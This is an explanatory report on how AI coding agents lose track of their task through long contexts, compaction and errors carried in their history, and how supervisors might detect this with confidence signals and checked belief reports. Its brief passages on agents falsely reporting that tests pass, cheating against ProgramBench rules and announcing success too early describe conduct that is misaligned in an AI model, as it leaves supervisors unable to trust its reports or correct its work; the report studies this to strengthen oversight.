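# Making an AI agent's loss of task understanding visible to its human supervisors

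## Agents, supervisors and what counts as losing understanding

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in many steps, using tools such as file editors and test runners. Developers give these agents jobs ranging from fixing a single bug to moving an application onto a new database. The developer who hands over the job stays responsible for the result and can interrupt the agent, correct it or reject its work. The developer is therefore the agent's supervisor, roughly as a pilot is an autopilot's.

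During a long job, an agent can lose track of things it had right earlier, such as what a function returns, which design it had settled on, or what the supervisor told it to leave alone. Its messages may sound as sure as before, and if the supervisor doesn't notice the problem, the resulting mistake goes into the product. Machine-learning researchers look for signs of this loss in what an agent writes, does and computes internally. Human-factors researchers, who study pilots and other people in charge of automated systems, ask why people miss such failures and which warnings they act on.

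### How a coding agent works

*Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. The model itself only turns text into text, so it can't open a file or run a test. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format, and another program, the harness, carries it out. According to course slides from UT Austin, nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses "harness" in *How Claude Code works* for the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees.

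In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a minimal agent, Ark, whose main loop is 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the harness prompts the model to choose the next tool. If the model returns "finish", the loop ends. Otherwise, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to a record and prompts the model again.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) traces an example through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to fix a TypeError in main.py. The model requests the file's contents, and the harness fetches them. The model then locates a problem on line 42 and requests a patch, which the harness applies. Next the model requests a run of the test suite, and the harness returns a long page of results. The cycle continues until the model replies without requesting a tool, and the harness then shows that reply to the user.

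The model retains nothing between requests, so before each one the harness has to assemble all the text the model will work from. That text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount a model can take in at once. Some windows are large (Tirmazi and colleagues give a million tokens, or word fragments, for Claude Fable 5), but long sessions fill them. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with something shorter. Ark keeps the text much shorter by sending only the task, the project's standing instructions, a list of the files and searches so far, and the four most recent steps in full. If the model read a file six steps ago, the text still includes the file's name but not its contents. Ark's instructions also discourage the model from reading the same file twice.

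What an agent "knows" at a given moment depends on the harness as much as on the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) makes the related point that a harness update can change an agent's behavior even if the model stays the same.

### What the supervisor sees

The supervisor sees much less information than the model receives. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which Claude Code fixes a login bug, and marks each item by how much of it reaches the user's screen. When the agent reads the main login file, the model receives 2,400 tokens of code and the user sees one line naming the file. When the tests run, the model receives 1,200 tokens of output and the user sees the number of passes. The user does see the agent's explanation of the bug, its edits and a closing summary, which ends with the assurance that all tests pass. Anthropic's illustrative figures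 for the bug fix add up to about 11,800 tokens in the context window, of which about 2,200 appear in full on the screen.

A supervisor who wants more can open the session log, which Claude Code keeps as a plain text file. But logs have limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, the model's reasoning passes between requests as a short summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers decode.

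Few supervisors follow every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. Manual approval was the default at the time, but recent versions default to an automatic mode, in which a classifier blocks risky actions and the user approves very little. The classifier does not check whether the agent still understands the task.

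Supervisors who step in only when something looks wrong will miss problems they can't see. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers supervise agents on their own projects and divided the work into seven stages, including waiting and review. During review, the supervisor depends on what the agent hands over. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who found agents' code hard to review. Some coped by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) argues that checks on behavior and output may not show how a change fits into the surrounding codebase. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 9 named outdated or incorrect context.

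### The task model and its loss

The task model is what the agent currently takes to be true of the codebase, the goal, the constraints and its own progress. Supervisors and researchers have to infer it from what the agent writes and does, or from the underlying AI model's internal activity.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, give the closest formal counterpart. They write the agent's belief at step *t* as

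$$b_t(s_t) = P(s_t \mid h_t),$$

the probability it assigns to each possible true state $s_t$ of the world, given the history $h_t$ of what it has seen and done. Reliability fails, in their account, when the belief drifts away from the true state and the agent goes on acting on it. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, split the state in two: a log of the interaction, which the agent can read in full, and the underlying system, which it sees only through its tools. The split is useful here, because a task model can be wrong about either part. It can be wrong about the code, or about what the supervisor asked for an hour ago. The assumption that the agent can read the whole log holds only until the session outgrows the context window.

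Loss of understanding is a decline in the accuracy of the task model during a run, which is one attempt at one task from start to finish. For example, an agent reworking the refund code of a billing service might read the ledger module early on and correctly note that amounts are in cents. Two hours later, it might write a function that treats them as dollars, even though the module hasn't changed.

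Several other things produce the same broken refund function, and they call for different remedies.

An agent may never have understood the task in the first place. One of Valente's test tasks asked Ark to rename a search function throughout a small shop application. Ark changed the definition and the visible test but left one module calling the old name. The visible tests passed and the hidden ones crashed. Nothing in Valente's account suggests that Ark had ever registered the module's dependence on the old name, so it apparently had no understanding of that dependence to lose. An early gap like this can still spread. Zhang and colleagues describe how a mistake in the history becomes part of what the agent takes as given in later steps.

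An agent can also get stuck simply because a task is hard. It might look for a deadlock that occurs once in a thousand runs, describe the locks accurately, list correctly what it has tried, and still not find the cause. Its task model is accurate, so reminding it of the facts would not help, but a stronger model or a human expert might.

Then there is the codebase that moves. A colleague merges a change while the agent is at work, and a timeout that used to be in seconds is now in milliseconds. The agent's belief was true when it formed and is false now. By accuracy alone this looks just like loss, and the damage may be the same, but the cause lies outside the agent and a mechanical check can catch it. Claude Code, for instance, adds a note to the model's context when a file it has read changes on disk. (If the agent made the change itself and later works from the old version, that is loss.)

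The remaining case is deception, in which an agent's task model is accurate but its report is deliberately false. For example, an agent might see two refund tests fail and report that all the tests pass. An agent whose context no longer holds the test results might write the same sentence by mistake. The supervisor cannot tell from the sentence alone whether the agent is deceptive or mistaken. This is one reason for interest in linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's internal activations.

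### Three quantities

It helps to distinguish three quantities: the accuracy of the task model, the agent's confidence in it, and the supervisor's estimate of its accuracy. In an invented example, suppose ten facts matter for the refund job. After one hour, the agent has nine of them right. It gives its answers an average probability of 0.9, and the supervisor would also guess nine out of ten. Two hours later, the agent has only five right.

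| | After one hour | After three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the task model | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Agent's confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Supervisor's belief about the accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The supervisor still sees the same kind of output as before. The edits look competent and the tests pass, perhaps because no test covers refunds in cents. A loss of understanding is visible when the third number, the supervisor's estimate, follows the first. Here the loss would have been visible if that estimate had dropped to about 0.5, whatever the agent's own confidence did.

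The agent's confidence is only one possible link between the other two numbers. It might fall to 0.5 in a log that nobody opens, so the supervisor never learns of the drop. Or it might stay at 0.9 while a strange edit reveals that the agent has lost understanding of the task. A supervisor who is always suspicious and assumes 0.5 will be right after three hours but badly wrong after one, and will waste time rechecking good work. The opposite habit, automation complacency, is checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants.

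Counting ten facts equally is a simplification, because losing the instruction never to touch the live customer database matters more than losing the name of a helper function.

### Scoring a signal

A candidate signal is anything that might improve the supervisor's estimate of whether the agent has lost understanding. Researchers usually score signals against whether the run failed, because failure is easier to record than loss of understanding. But an agent can succeed after losing a fact it no longer needs, and it can fail a hard task with its understanding intact.

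Suppose some signal gives each of ten runs a risk score. Four runs failed, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Six succeeded, with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. The harness warns the supervisor whenever the score reaches 0.55. Three of the four failures trigger a warning. These are hits, so the hit rate is 3/4, or 0.75. One of the six successes also triggers a warning. This is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 1/6, or about 0.17. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all four failures but causes false alarms on three of the six successes.

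AUROC measures the signal without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Here the failure has the higher score in 19 of the 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Oh and colleagues tested the confidence that two models stated in their own words on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and got AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69.

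A high AUROC can be misleading when the runs come from different tasks. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and fails once, then attempts a hard task ten times and fails nine times. A signal that gives every easy run 0.2 and every hard run 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task. Within-task AUROC, which compares only failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, is 0.5. It is therefore a better measure of whether a signal detects loss of understanding rather than task difficulty.

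Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among runs where a calibrated agent states a 0.8 chance of success, about 80% succeed. A signal can rank runs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If an agent states 0.91 on each of five runs that fail and 0.97 on each of five that succeed, every failure has a lower confidence than every success, so the AUROC is 1.0. But the average stated confidence is 0.94, and only half the runs succeeded. An agent that states 0.5 on each of the same ten runs is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

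Gaps this large also occur outside invented examples. Zhang and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.31 for the final-step confidence of a standard agent on simulated household tasks. This error is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate. Which property matters more depends on who uses the number. A harness that warns below 0.95 would catch all five failures in the example with no false alarms, provided someone had used earlier runs to set the threshold. A supervisor who sees "0.91" on the screen and takes it at face value would miss all five.

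## How a coding agent loses track of its task

The agent in the refund example could have gone wrong in several ways. It might have overlooked its early note about cents among the other text in its context window. Compaction might have removed the note. The agent might have treated an early mistake in its history as fact from then on. Or it might have written the function correctly and then broken it with a later edit. Researchers have studied all of these failures, but mostly by measuring success rates rather than the agent's beliefs.

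### Long contexts

A model can have a fact in its context window and still fail to use it. Researchers call the decline in performance on longer inputs "context rot". Tirmazi and colleagues describe an "effective context window", the length beyond which a model's reasoning becomes unacceptably poor, and note that it is often much shorter than the official limit.

Input length may not be the main reason an agent loses track of its task. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports 126,473 retrieval trials on five small open models. The amount of attention that stayed on the relevant passage explained 35–58% of the variance in lost accuracy, while input length explained 2–8%. Text that resembled the target passage caused the loss. Codebases are full of such text. For example, a billing service might have three refund functions, one of which works in dollars. *Engineering Reliable Coding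 Agents* (2026) notes that repetition in the history can also make an obsolete plan look current.

Larger models handle long inputs better, but only up to a point. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, on inputs of at least 128,000 tokens. Several did quite well on easier questions, but their scores fell sharply when the questions got harder.

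The number of dependent steps seems to affect agents more than the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents over horizons of 2 to 32 and found that each doubling cut the odds of success by about a third. With limited context, each doubling cut the odds in half, though one would expect the limit to help if long text were the problem. *ProgramDistill* (2026) reports a similar pattern for nine models making chains of dependent software repairs. The average prompt mostly stopped growing at a depth of four, but scores kept falling. Neither result shows that the agents lost anything they once knew, because longer chains are harder even for an agent that forgets nothing.

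### How compaction works

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the default compaction procedure in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Most other harnesses use a similar procedure.

1. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold, typically 90–95% of the context window.
2. At the threshold, it asks the model to summarize the work so far, including any "constraints, or preferences that should persist".
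3. It starts a fresh context containing the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent works on from there. At the next compaction, the model summarizes a context that itself begins with a summary.

The full history usually remains on disk, so the harness could summarize it from scratch each time, but this would be slow and expensive. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 reduces an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens. Doing this afresh would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes for every query. Harnesses therefore build each summary on the last one.

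The harness has to compact the context before anyone knows what the agent will need from it. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to sending one message to a person who will then face a question the sender hasn't seen. The smallest compacted context that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would do so. They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items, after telling it that the only later questions would be whether some item was on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this job, made far fewer errors at the same size. Few coding tasks require that kind of recall, though.

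The main alternative to a model-written summary is mechanical pruning. A mechanical compactor uses a fixed rule, without calling a model, to keep, shorten or drop each entry according to its type and position. It might keep every user message and replace old tool outputs with a placeholder. Some mechanical compactors also give the agent a tool for searching the full history.

In the refund example, a summary might reduce an hour of reading to "reviewed the ledger module", while a mechanical compactor might delete the module's code but keep the agent's own sentence about cents. If the compactor deleted that sentence too, the agent could look it up, but only if it suspected something was missing. A summary also rewords what it keeps, which can turn a tentative remark into a firm conclusion.

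On benchmarks, none of the five methods that Salle and colleagues tried beat the default summary. Pruning old tool outputs before summarizing did about as well as the default. Access to the text lost in summarizing evidently isn't enough to improve results. Saving the full history to a file made little difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers, and it lowered the score of the older GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.38 to about 0.24.

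The timing of summaries also matters. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small model summarize its work at fixed intervals on competition mathematics. The summaries corrected 1,486 wrong answers but made 1,009 right answers wrong. In a search task, a badly timed summary erased four facts the model had already verified, and it ended up guessing. When the researchers let models decide when to summarize, some did so at unhelpful moments and others never did, until the researchers gave them a short list of conditions for doing so.

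### What compaction drops

Compaction looks nearly harmless when measured by task scores. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks when the harness compacts frequently. Salle and colleagues also found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or 380,000.

But the summaries in those experiments increasingly left out the task's rules. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task has three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary drops a rule, nothing later restates it. Models differed widely, with Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and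 GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why.

Salle and colleagues argue that the damage from compaction doesn't show up in benchmarks because an agent can reread its files. Most of what it forgets about the code is still on disk, whereas an instruction from the user may exist only in the conversation. They checked whether 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction. About 19% did not. The loss was 6% for descriptions of what to build, 36% for instructions about how to work, and 37% for instructions about what to leave alone. Language models extracted the constraints and judged whether they survived, and a second judge put the overall loss at 24.5%. The study did not track what the agents did afterwards. Still, a supervisor who checks only that the requested feature works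 could miss the loss of the other two kinds of instruction, which compaction drops more often.

Agents' summaries can also add permissions or restrictions that nothing in the record supports. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found that this was rare for two open models on synthetic tasks. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and invented permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%.

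One remedy is to stop summarizing summaries. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a compactor that discards its earlier output and works only from original content. It matched or improved on the usual performance on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, at up to half the cost.

### An agent that lost its own solution

In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) asked whether an agent continues its earlier work after compaction. They found their test case in a batch of automatically generated coding sessions, in which one agent builds a small project for a "user" played by another model. The coding agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in the Pi harness. Because the model ran locally, the researchers could read all its reasoning.

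The user complained that text copied from Pi's window with the mouse came out with stray line breaks, trailing spaces and extra indentation. They wanted to know why, to have one case fixed through an ordinary Pi extension, and to learn what an extension could not do. The agent read Pi's code and concluded that an extension can access the live object that runs Pi's screen. In its reasoning, it decided to capture that object through an invisible widget and wrap its copy function, so that an ordinary mouse selection would copy cleanly.

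Compaction happened before the agent had written any of the extension, and the new context contained none of the reasoning behind the decision. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that "The mouse-selection copy has no hook", meaning that an extension had no point at which to step in. When the user pushed back, the agent found the hook again. Pi's code had not changed in the meantime, so this is a loss of understanding in the strict sense.

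Woolford and Suzuki saved the exact state of the session just before the compaction, including the conversation, the files and the terminal log. They then restarted it from that point many times with different compactors:

- **Pi default** has the model write a summary under fixed headings. The summarizer doesn't see the agent's reasoning, and the agent has no tool for looking things up later.
- **pi-vcc**, a popular add-on, is mechanical. It keeps the latest stretch of the session and a digest of the rest. Its search tool does not reach old reasoning.
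- **TC** (transparent-compact-pi) is Woolford's own mechanical compactor. It keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible prose, word for word and in order, and shortens each tool call to a signature. It tells the agent what kinds of content are gone and warns it to treat its earlier statements as claims. Its lookup tool does reach old reasoning.

A run counted as keeping the direction if the extension it committed hooked into Pi's own mouse copy. Three instances of Claude Opus scored the code without knowing which compactor had produced it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

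| Model | Condition | Runs that kept the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC | 24 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without its guidance to the agent | 20 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without access to old reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi default | 13 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | TC without access to old reasoning | 14 of 20 |
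| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi default | 0 of 20 |

The decision was stable in the uncompacted runs, which shows that compaction disturbed it. TC did significantly better than both pi-vcc (p = 0.0028) and Pi default (p = 0.0052). Removing TC's guidance made no significant difference, but only a large difference would have been detectable with 35 runs.

TC also did better than the alternatives when the old reasoning, the only place where the agent had stated its decision, was unavailable. This is probably because what the agent wrote next hinted at the decision, and TC keeps such remarks verbatim. For instance, just after the idea first took shape, the agent remarked that it would check how extensions connect to the screen object. Of the 28 runs that later echoed this remark, 21 kept the direction, compared with 19 of the 42 runs that didn't echo it.

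In the main comparison, 56 runs changed direction, but not all of them had lost understanding of the task. Thirty-five wrongly concluded that an extension could not hook Pi's copy function. Most of the others preferred a simpler or less fragile design, or ran out of time.

The false belief was a doubt that the agent had already resolved. Six of the 15 uncompacted runs raised the same kind of doubt, and all six resolved it. After compaction, an agent could easily derive the doubt again from Pi's code, but it no longer had the answer. Across all the compacted Qwen runs, agents kept the plan more often when they had restated it before rereading the code (65 of 76 runs) than when they had not (38 of 86). This comparison was exploratory, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

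### Mistaking a summary for a finding

All 35 summaries that Qwen wrote under Pi default contained a negative statement about hooking the copy function, and 26 contained a flat claim that it was impossible. The agents often adopted this conclusion as their own. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API to intercept copySelection". Before compaction, the agent had settled on a way to do it. The model produced the false conclusion while summarizing, and when it resumed the task, it mistook that conclusion for something it had established. Woolford and Suzuki call this a confusion of source and compare it to the errors people make when they misremember where a belief came from.

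In 31 of the 35 runs, these agents mentioned compaction or referred to the summary or their earlier work as something reported to them. In twelve runs, they checked a particular claim against the code or reran a test, but the claim was almost always about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. They generally accepted the conclusion about the hook without checking it.

Under all the compactors, nearly every agent showed some awareness of compaction, which Pi announces each time. That awareness alone did not distinguish the runs that kept the direction from those that lost it. What the agents looked up seems to have mattered more. With TC's guidance, agents asked about the earlier design or decisions in 8 of 37 lookups. Six of these returned the original plan, and five of those six agents began following it at once and kept the direction. Without the guidance, agents also made 37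 lookups but never asked about the design.

A supervisor therefore learns little about whether the agent is on track from a remark such as "I'm working from a summary". A belief report from one of the confused agents would probably have listed the false conclusion as confirmed.

How much harm the false summaries did is less clear. In the Qwen runs, the strength of the summary's claim had no clear relation to the outcome, and several agents overturned a strongly negative claim. On GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries presented the investigation as finished, and 16 concluded that there was no supported hook. Every Terra run lost the direction, but the model's reasoning is hidden, so nobody can check whether the same confusion occurred there.

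These results come from one moment in one session. Woolford and Suzuki looked for others and found only a handful of less clear-cut cases. They chose this one because the agent had lost track of its task, and the original session ran under pi-vcc, so pi-vcc may look worse here than it would on average. Woolford also has an interest in TC doing well. Advance registration and blind scoring limit bias in the results but not in the choice of case. In an earlier study by Woolford, TC's advantage at retaining facts shrank with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The experiment is good evidence that compaction alone can replace a correct belief with a false one, but the percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

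### Errors that stay in the history

An agent's history also contains its mistakes, which the agent can treat as correct in later steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a missing filter in a database query, which can leave the final output internally consistent but wrong.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones, an effect it calls self-conditioning. This seems to happen even when nothing builds on the earlier mistakes. Asking the model to check its work did not fully fix the problem. Showing it only the most recent turns helped, but the task didn't depend on anything older.

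Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how failed actions in a model's history affect its later performance. They paused a small model partway through simulated household tasks and added failed actions and their error messages to its history. The added actions had changed nothing in the simulated house. Three such failures lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 points. Three neutral insertions of the same length lowered it by almost 6, so most of the harm came from the extra text. Across all their comparisons, failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

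*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a harness can make an agent's later work worse by removing an error from its history while the error remains in the stored work. The researchers took 319 saved states in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had stored a wrong value, and had another model take over the task. When they added a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. When they instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have stored the correct value all along, the figure fell from 50% to 44%. The correct value was in the context both times, but the rewritten history hid the fact that the stored value still needed fixing.

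The two studies are compatible. The failed actions in Wang and colleagues' study left no trace outside the conversation, so removing them does little harm, whereas the errors in Pakhomov and colleagues' study persisted in the environment. For a coding agent, a mistyped command is an error of the first kind, and a wrong edit to a file is one of the second.

Errors of the second kind also arise without any tampering. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their saved states from a larger set of ordinary runs. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of these runs, and 393 of those had a wrong value in place that the agent's own tool had confirmed as set. The tool had correctly confirmed that it stored what the agent asked for, but this did not show whether the value was right.

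### Good work undone

Sometimes an agent writes the right code and then abandons or breaks it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with known fixes. In each of these runs, the agent had reached the right functions but ended with a wrong patch. The researchers classified 39.7% of the runs as coherence collapse, meaning that the final patch abandoned or broke the agent's own earlier progress. Most of the researchers are at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, and Columbia University's DAPLab lists the same analysis on a page also titled *Coherence Collapse* (2026).

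In the larger group of 266 runs, which the researchers call confused thrashing, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived. In the other 97 runs, the agent wrote something close to the known fix and later overwrote or corrupted it. Five of those intermediate versions were identical to the known fix, and all five passed the full test suite when the researchers resubmitted them.

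One of the five involved Django, a web framework. The fix was to skip a length check for text fields that have no maximum length, and the agent, running on Qwen3-32B, wrote it correctly. Fourteen steps later it made the fix again, but replaced a larger block of code and deleted a neighboring line that the class needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the original bug.

Long contexts explain only part of this. Thrashing accounted for 10.5% of failures among the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% among the longest, though agents may run longer because they are thrashing. Cases where an agent spoiled its own nearly correct fix made up 10–11% of failures at every run length.

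The classification measures how closely edits overlap with the known fix, not what the agent believed, so it can't settle whether the agent lost understanding. In the Django run, the agent repeated a finished fix, which suggests that it no longer considered the fix finished. Kim and colleagues instead attribute such cases to overconfident refinement. Thrashing may just mean that the problem is hard. The 39.7% figure also depends on the cutoffs, and other reasonable choices give figures from 36% to 56%. The models, GPT-5 and several versions of Qwen3, are now old.

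### How often it happens in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count from everyday work. It draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

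Tang and colleagues attribute 4.3% of the episodes, or about 690, to "context loss", in which the agent failed to carry earlier constraints or decisions forward. One agent went back to a design style the developer had abandoned, and another deleted something it had been told to keep. Misreadings of the codebase or the system were more common, at 11.6%. They happened most often because the agent acted before gathering enough information, so many of these agents had probably never understood the code.

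The true share of context loss could well be higher. In 27% of the episodes, the cause was not identifiable from the log. Another 36% fell into a residual category for instructions that the agent had clearly received but not followed, and an instruction lost in compaction could easily look the same in a log. The cause labels were also among the least reliable in the study, with two human experts agreeing on only 65% of a sample. Most sessions were short, with a median of three user messages in code editors and five at the command line, so many probably never reached a compaction. A loss that led to a bug nobody noticed would also be missing from the episodes.

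In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its work, usually by announcing success too early. Episodes became less frequent over the study period, but misreporting and violations of developers' constraints each made up a growing share of them.

Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 5.5% the developer took over. The agent corrected itself in 3%, or about 45 cases. That figure is low partly because the count would rarely include mistakes the agent caught before the developer objected.

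## Checking the agent's written account of the codebase

In most of the resolved episodes that Tang and colleagues counted, the agent fixed its mistake only after the developer objected. A supervisor might catch the problem earlier by asking the agent for a belief report (a structured account of its task model) partway through the job. At set intervals, the harness pauses the work and asks the agent to list the modules it knows about, how they depend on each other, which constraints the code has to respect, and what it hasn't looked at yet. A program then compares the list with the real code.

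Without the comparison, a belief report is little more useful than a progress update, because a confused agent like those in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment would probably report its false conclusion as fact.

### Theory of Code Space

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested this method on six language models. The benchmark adapts *Theory of Space* (2026), in which models explore a simulated space and write down a map of it as they go. Here, they explore a codebase instead. A program generates a small Python application of 27 to 30 modules, so the correct map exists before the agent starts. The main files have names like mod_a.py that don't indicate their purpose, and a few are leftovers that the application doesn't use.

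The agent has 20 actions. Opening a file, searching for a term, or inspecting the description of a single function uses one action. Searches return only file names and line numbers, so the agent has to open a file to learn much about it. After every three actions, the harness prompts the agent for a belief report, which doesn't count as an action.

The true map has 70 to 84 dependencies, or edges, each linking one file to another. They come in four types:

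- imports (about 67% of edges), which appear as an ordinary import line in the file
- calls (17%), where code in one module calls a function in another
- registry links (9%), where the application loads a module whose name appears only in a configuration file
- data flows (7%), where one module's output becomes another's input

A tool that only follows import lines would miss a third of the edges. Each codebase also contains 15 or 16 planted constraints. One forbids the processing stages from importing each other directly, and the agent can discover it from a test file that enforces it.

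An edge in the report counts as correct only if the agent gives the right source, target and type. Precision *P* is the share of the listed edges that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the true edges that the agent listed. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best final maps, with an average F1 of 0.676, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.664. A simple program that read configuration files first and then followed imports scored 0.577.

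The intermediate reports revealed more than the final scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 peaked at 0.33 after nine actions, and then the model dropped 12 correct edges between one report and the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, never dropped a correct edge and finished with an F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for Pro. Each of Gemini 3 Flash's reports covered only the three to five components it had looked at most recently.

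Sapunov ran each of these models only once on each of three codebases, and newer models have since replaced them all. The results show that an agent's reported map can collapse, but not how often this happens with current agents. The agents also only read code, without editing it. Sapunov has built a version in which the code changes partway through but has not yet reported results.

### When everything in the report is true

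Suppose a codebase has ten true edges. An agent lists eight edges in its first report, six of them correct. In its next report, it lists only three, all correct.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct edges | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong edges | 2 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Everything in the second report is true, but half of the correct map is missing. A supervisor who spot-checks a few statements measures only precision, and would conclude that the agent had improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final maps were an extreme case, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.14.

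F1 catches the drop here, but it can miss others. Imagine that the second report instead had six right edges and two wrong ones, and that three of the six were new. F1 would still be 0.67, even though the agent had dropped half of what it had right before. To detect loss, a checker needs to compare each report with the one before it. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the sets of correct edges in the two reports, the share retained is

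$$\frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1|} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5.$$

*Theory of Space* includes a stability measure with the same purpose, which tracks whether the model's beliefs about objects it has already seen get worse over time. If the agent is editing the codebase, the checker would also have to exclude edges the agent deliberately removed from the code.

### What a poor report can mean

In Sapunov's main experiments, the earlier reports stayed in the agent's context, so the 12 edges that Gemini 2.5 Pro left out were still there in its previous report. Its collapse may therefore not have been forgetting, and Sapunov suggests that some models may write each report as a fresh summary instead of updating the last one. If so, the model might have used the missing edges correctly in a task that called for them. The experiments didn't test this, because the agents never had to use their maps.

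There is other evidence that the weaker models left out much of what they had read. One baseline opened 13 files at random, copied out their import lines, and recovered 55% of all the imports. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each opened about 12 files but reported only 11–12% of the imports. An import line is about the plainest fact in a file, so these models are unlikely to have misunderstood most of the ones they read.

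The wording of the request also matters. When Sapunov added clearer definitions and worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 rose from 0.328 to 0.469 on the same codebases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose only from 0.639 to 0.664. Every model had scored zero on the planted constraints with the old wording, so anyone who tested only that version would have concluded that no model could discover a constraint. With the new wording, the best three models scored between 0.52 and 0.78, though only with lenient matching.

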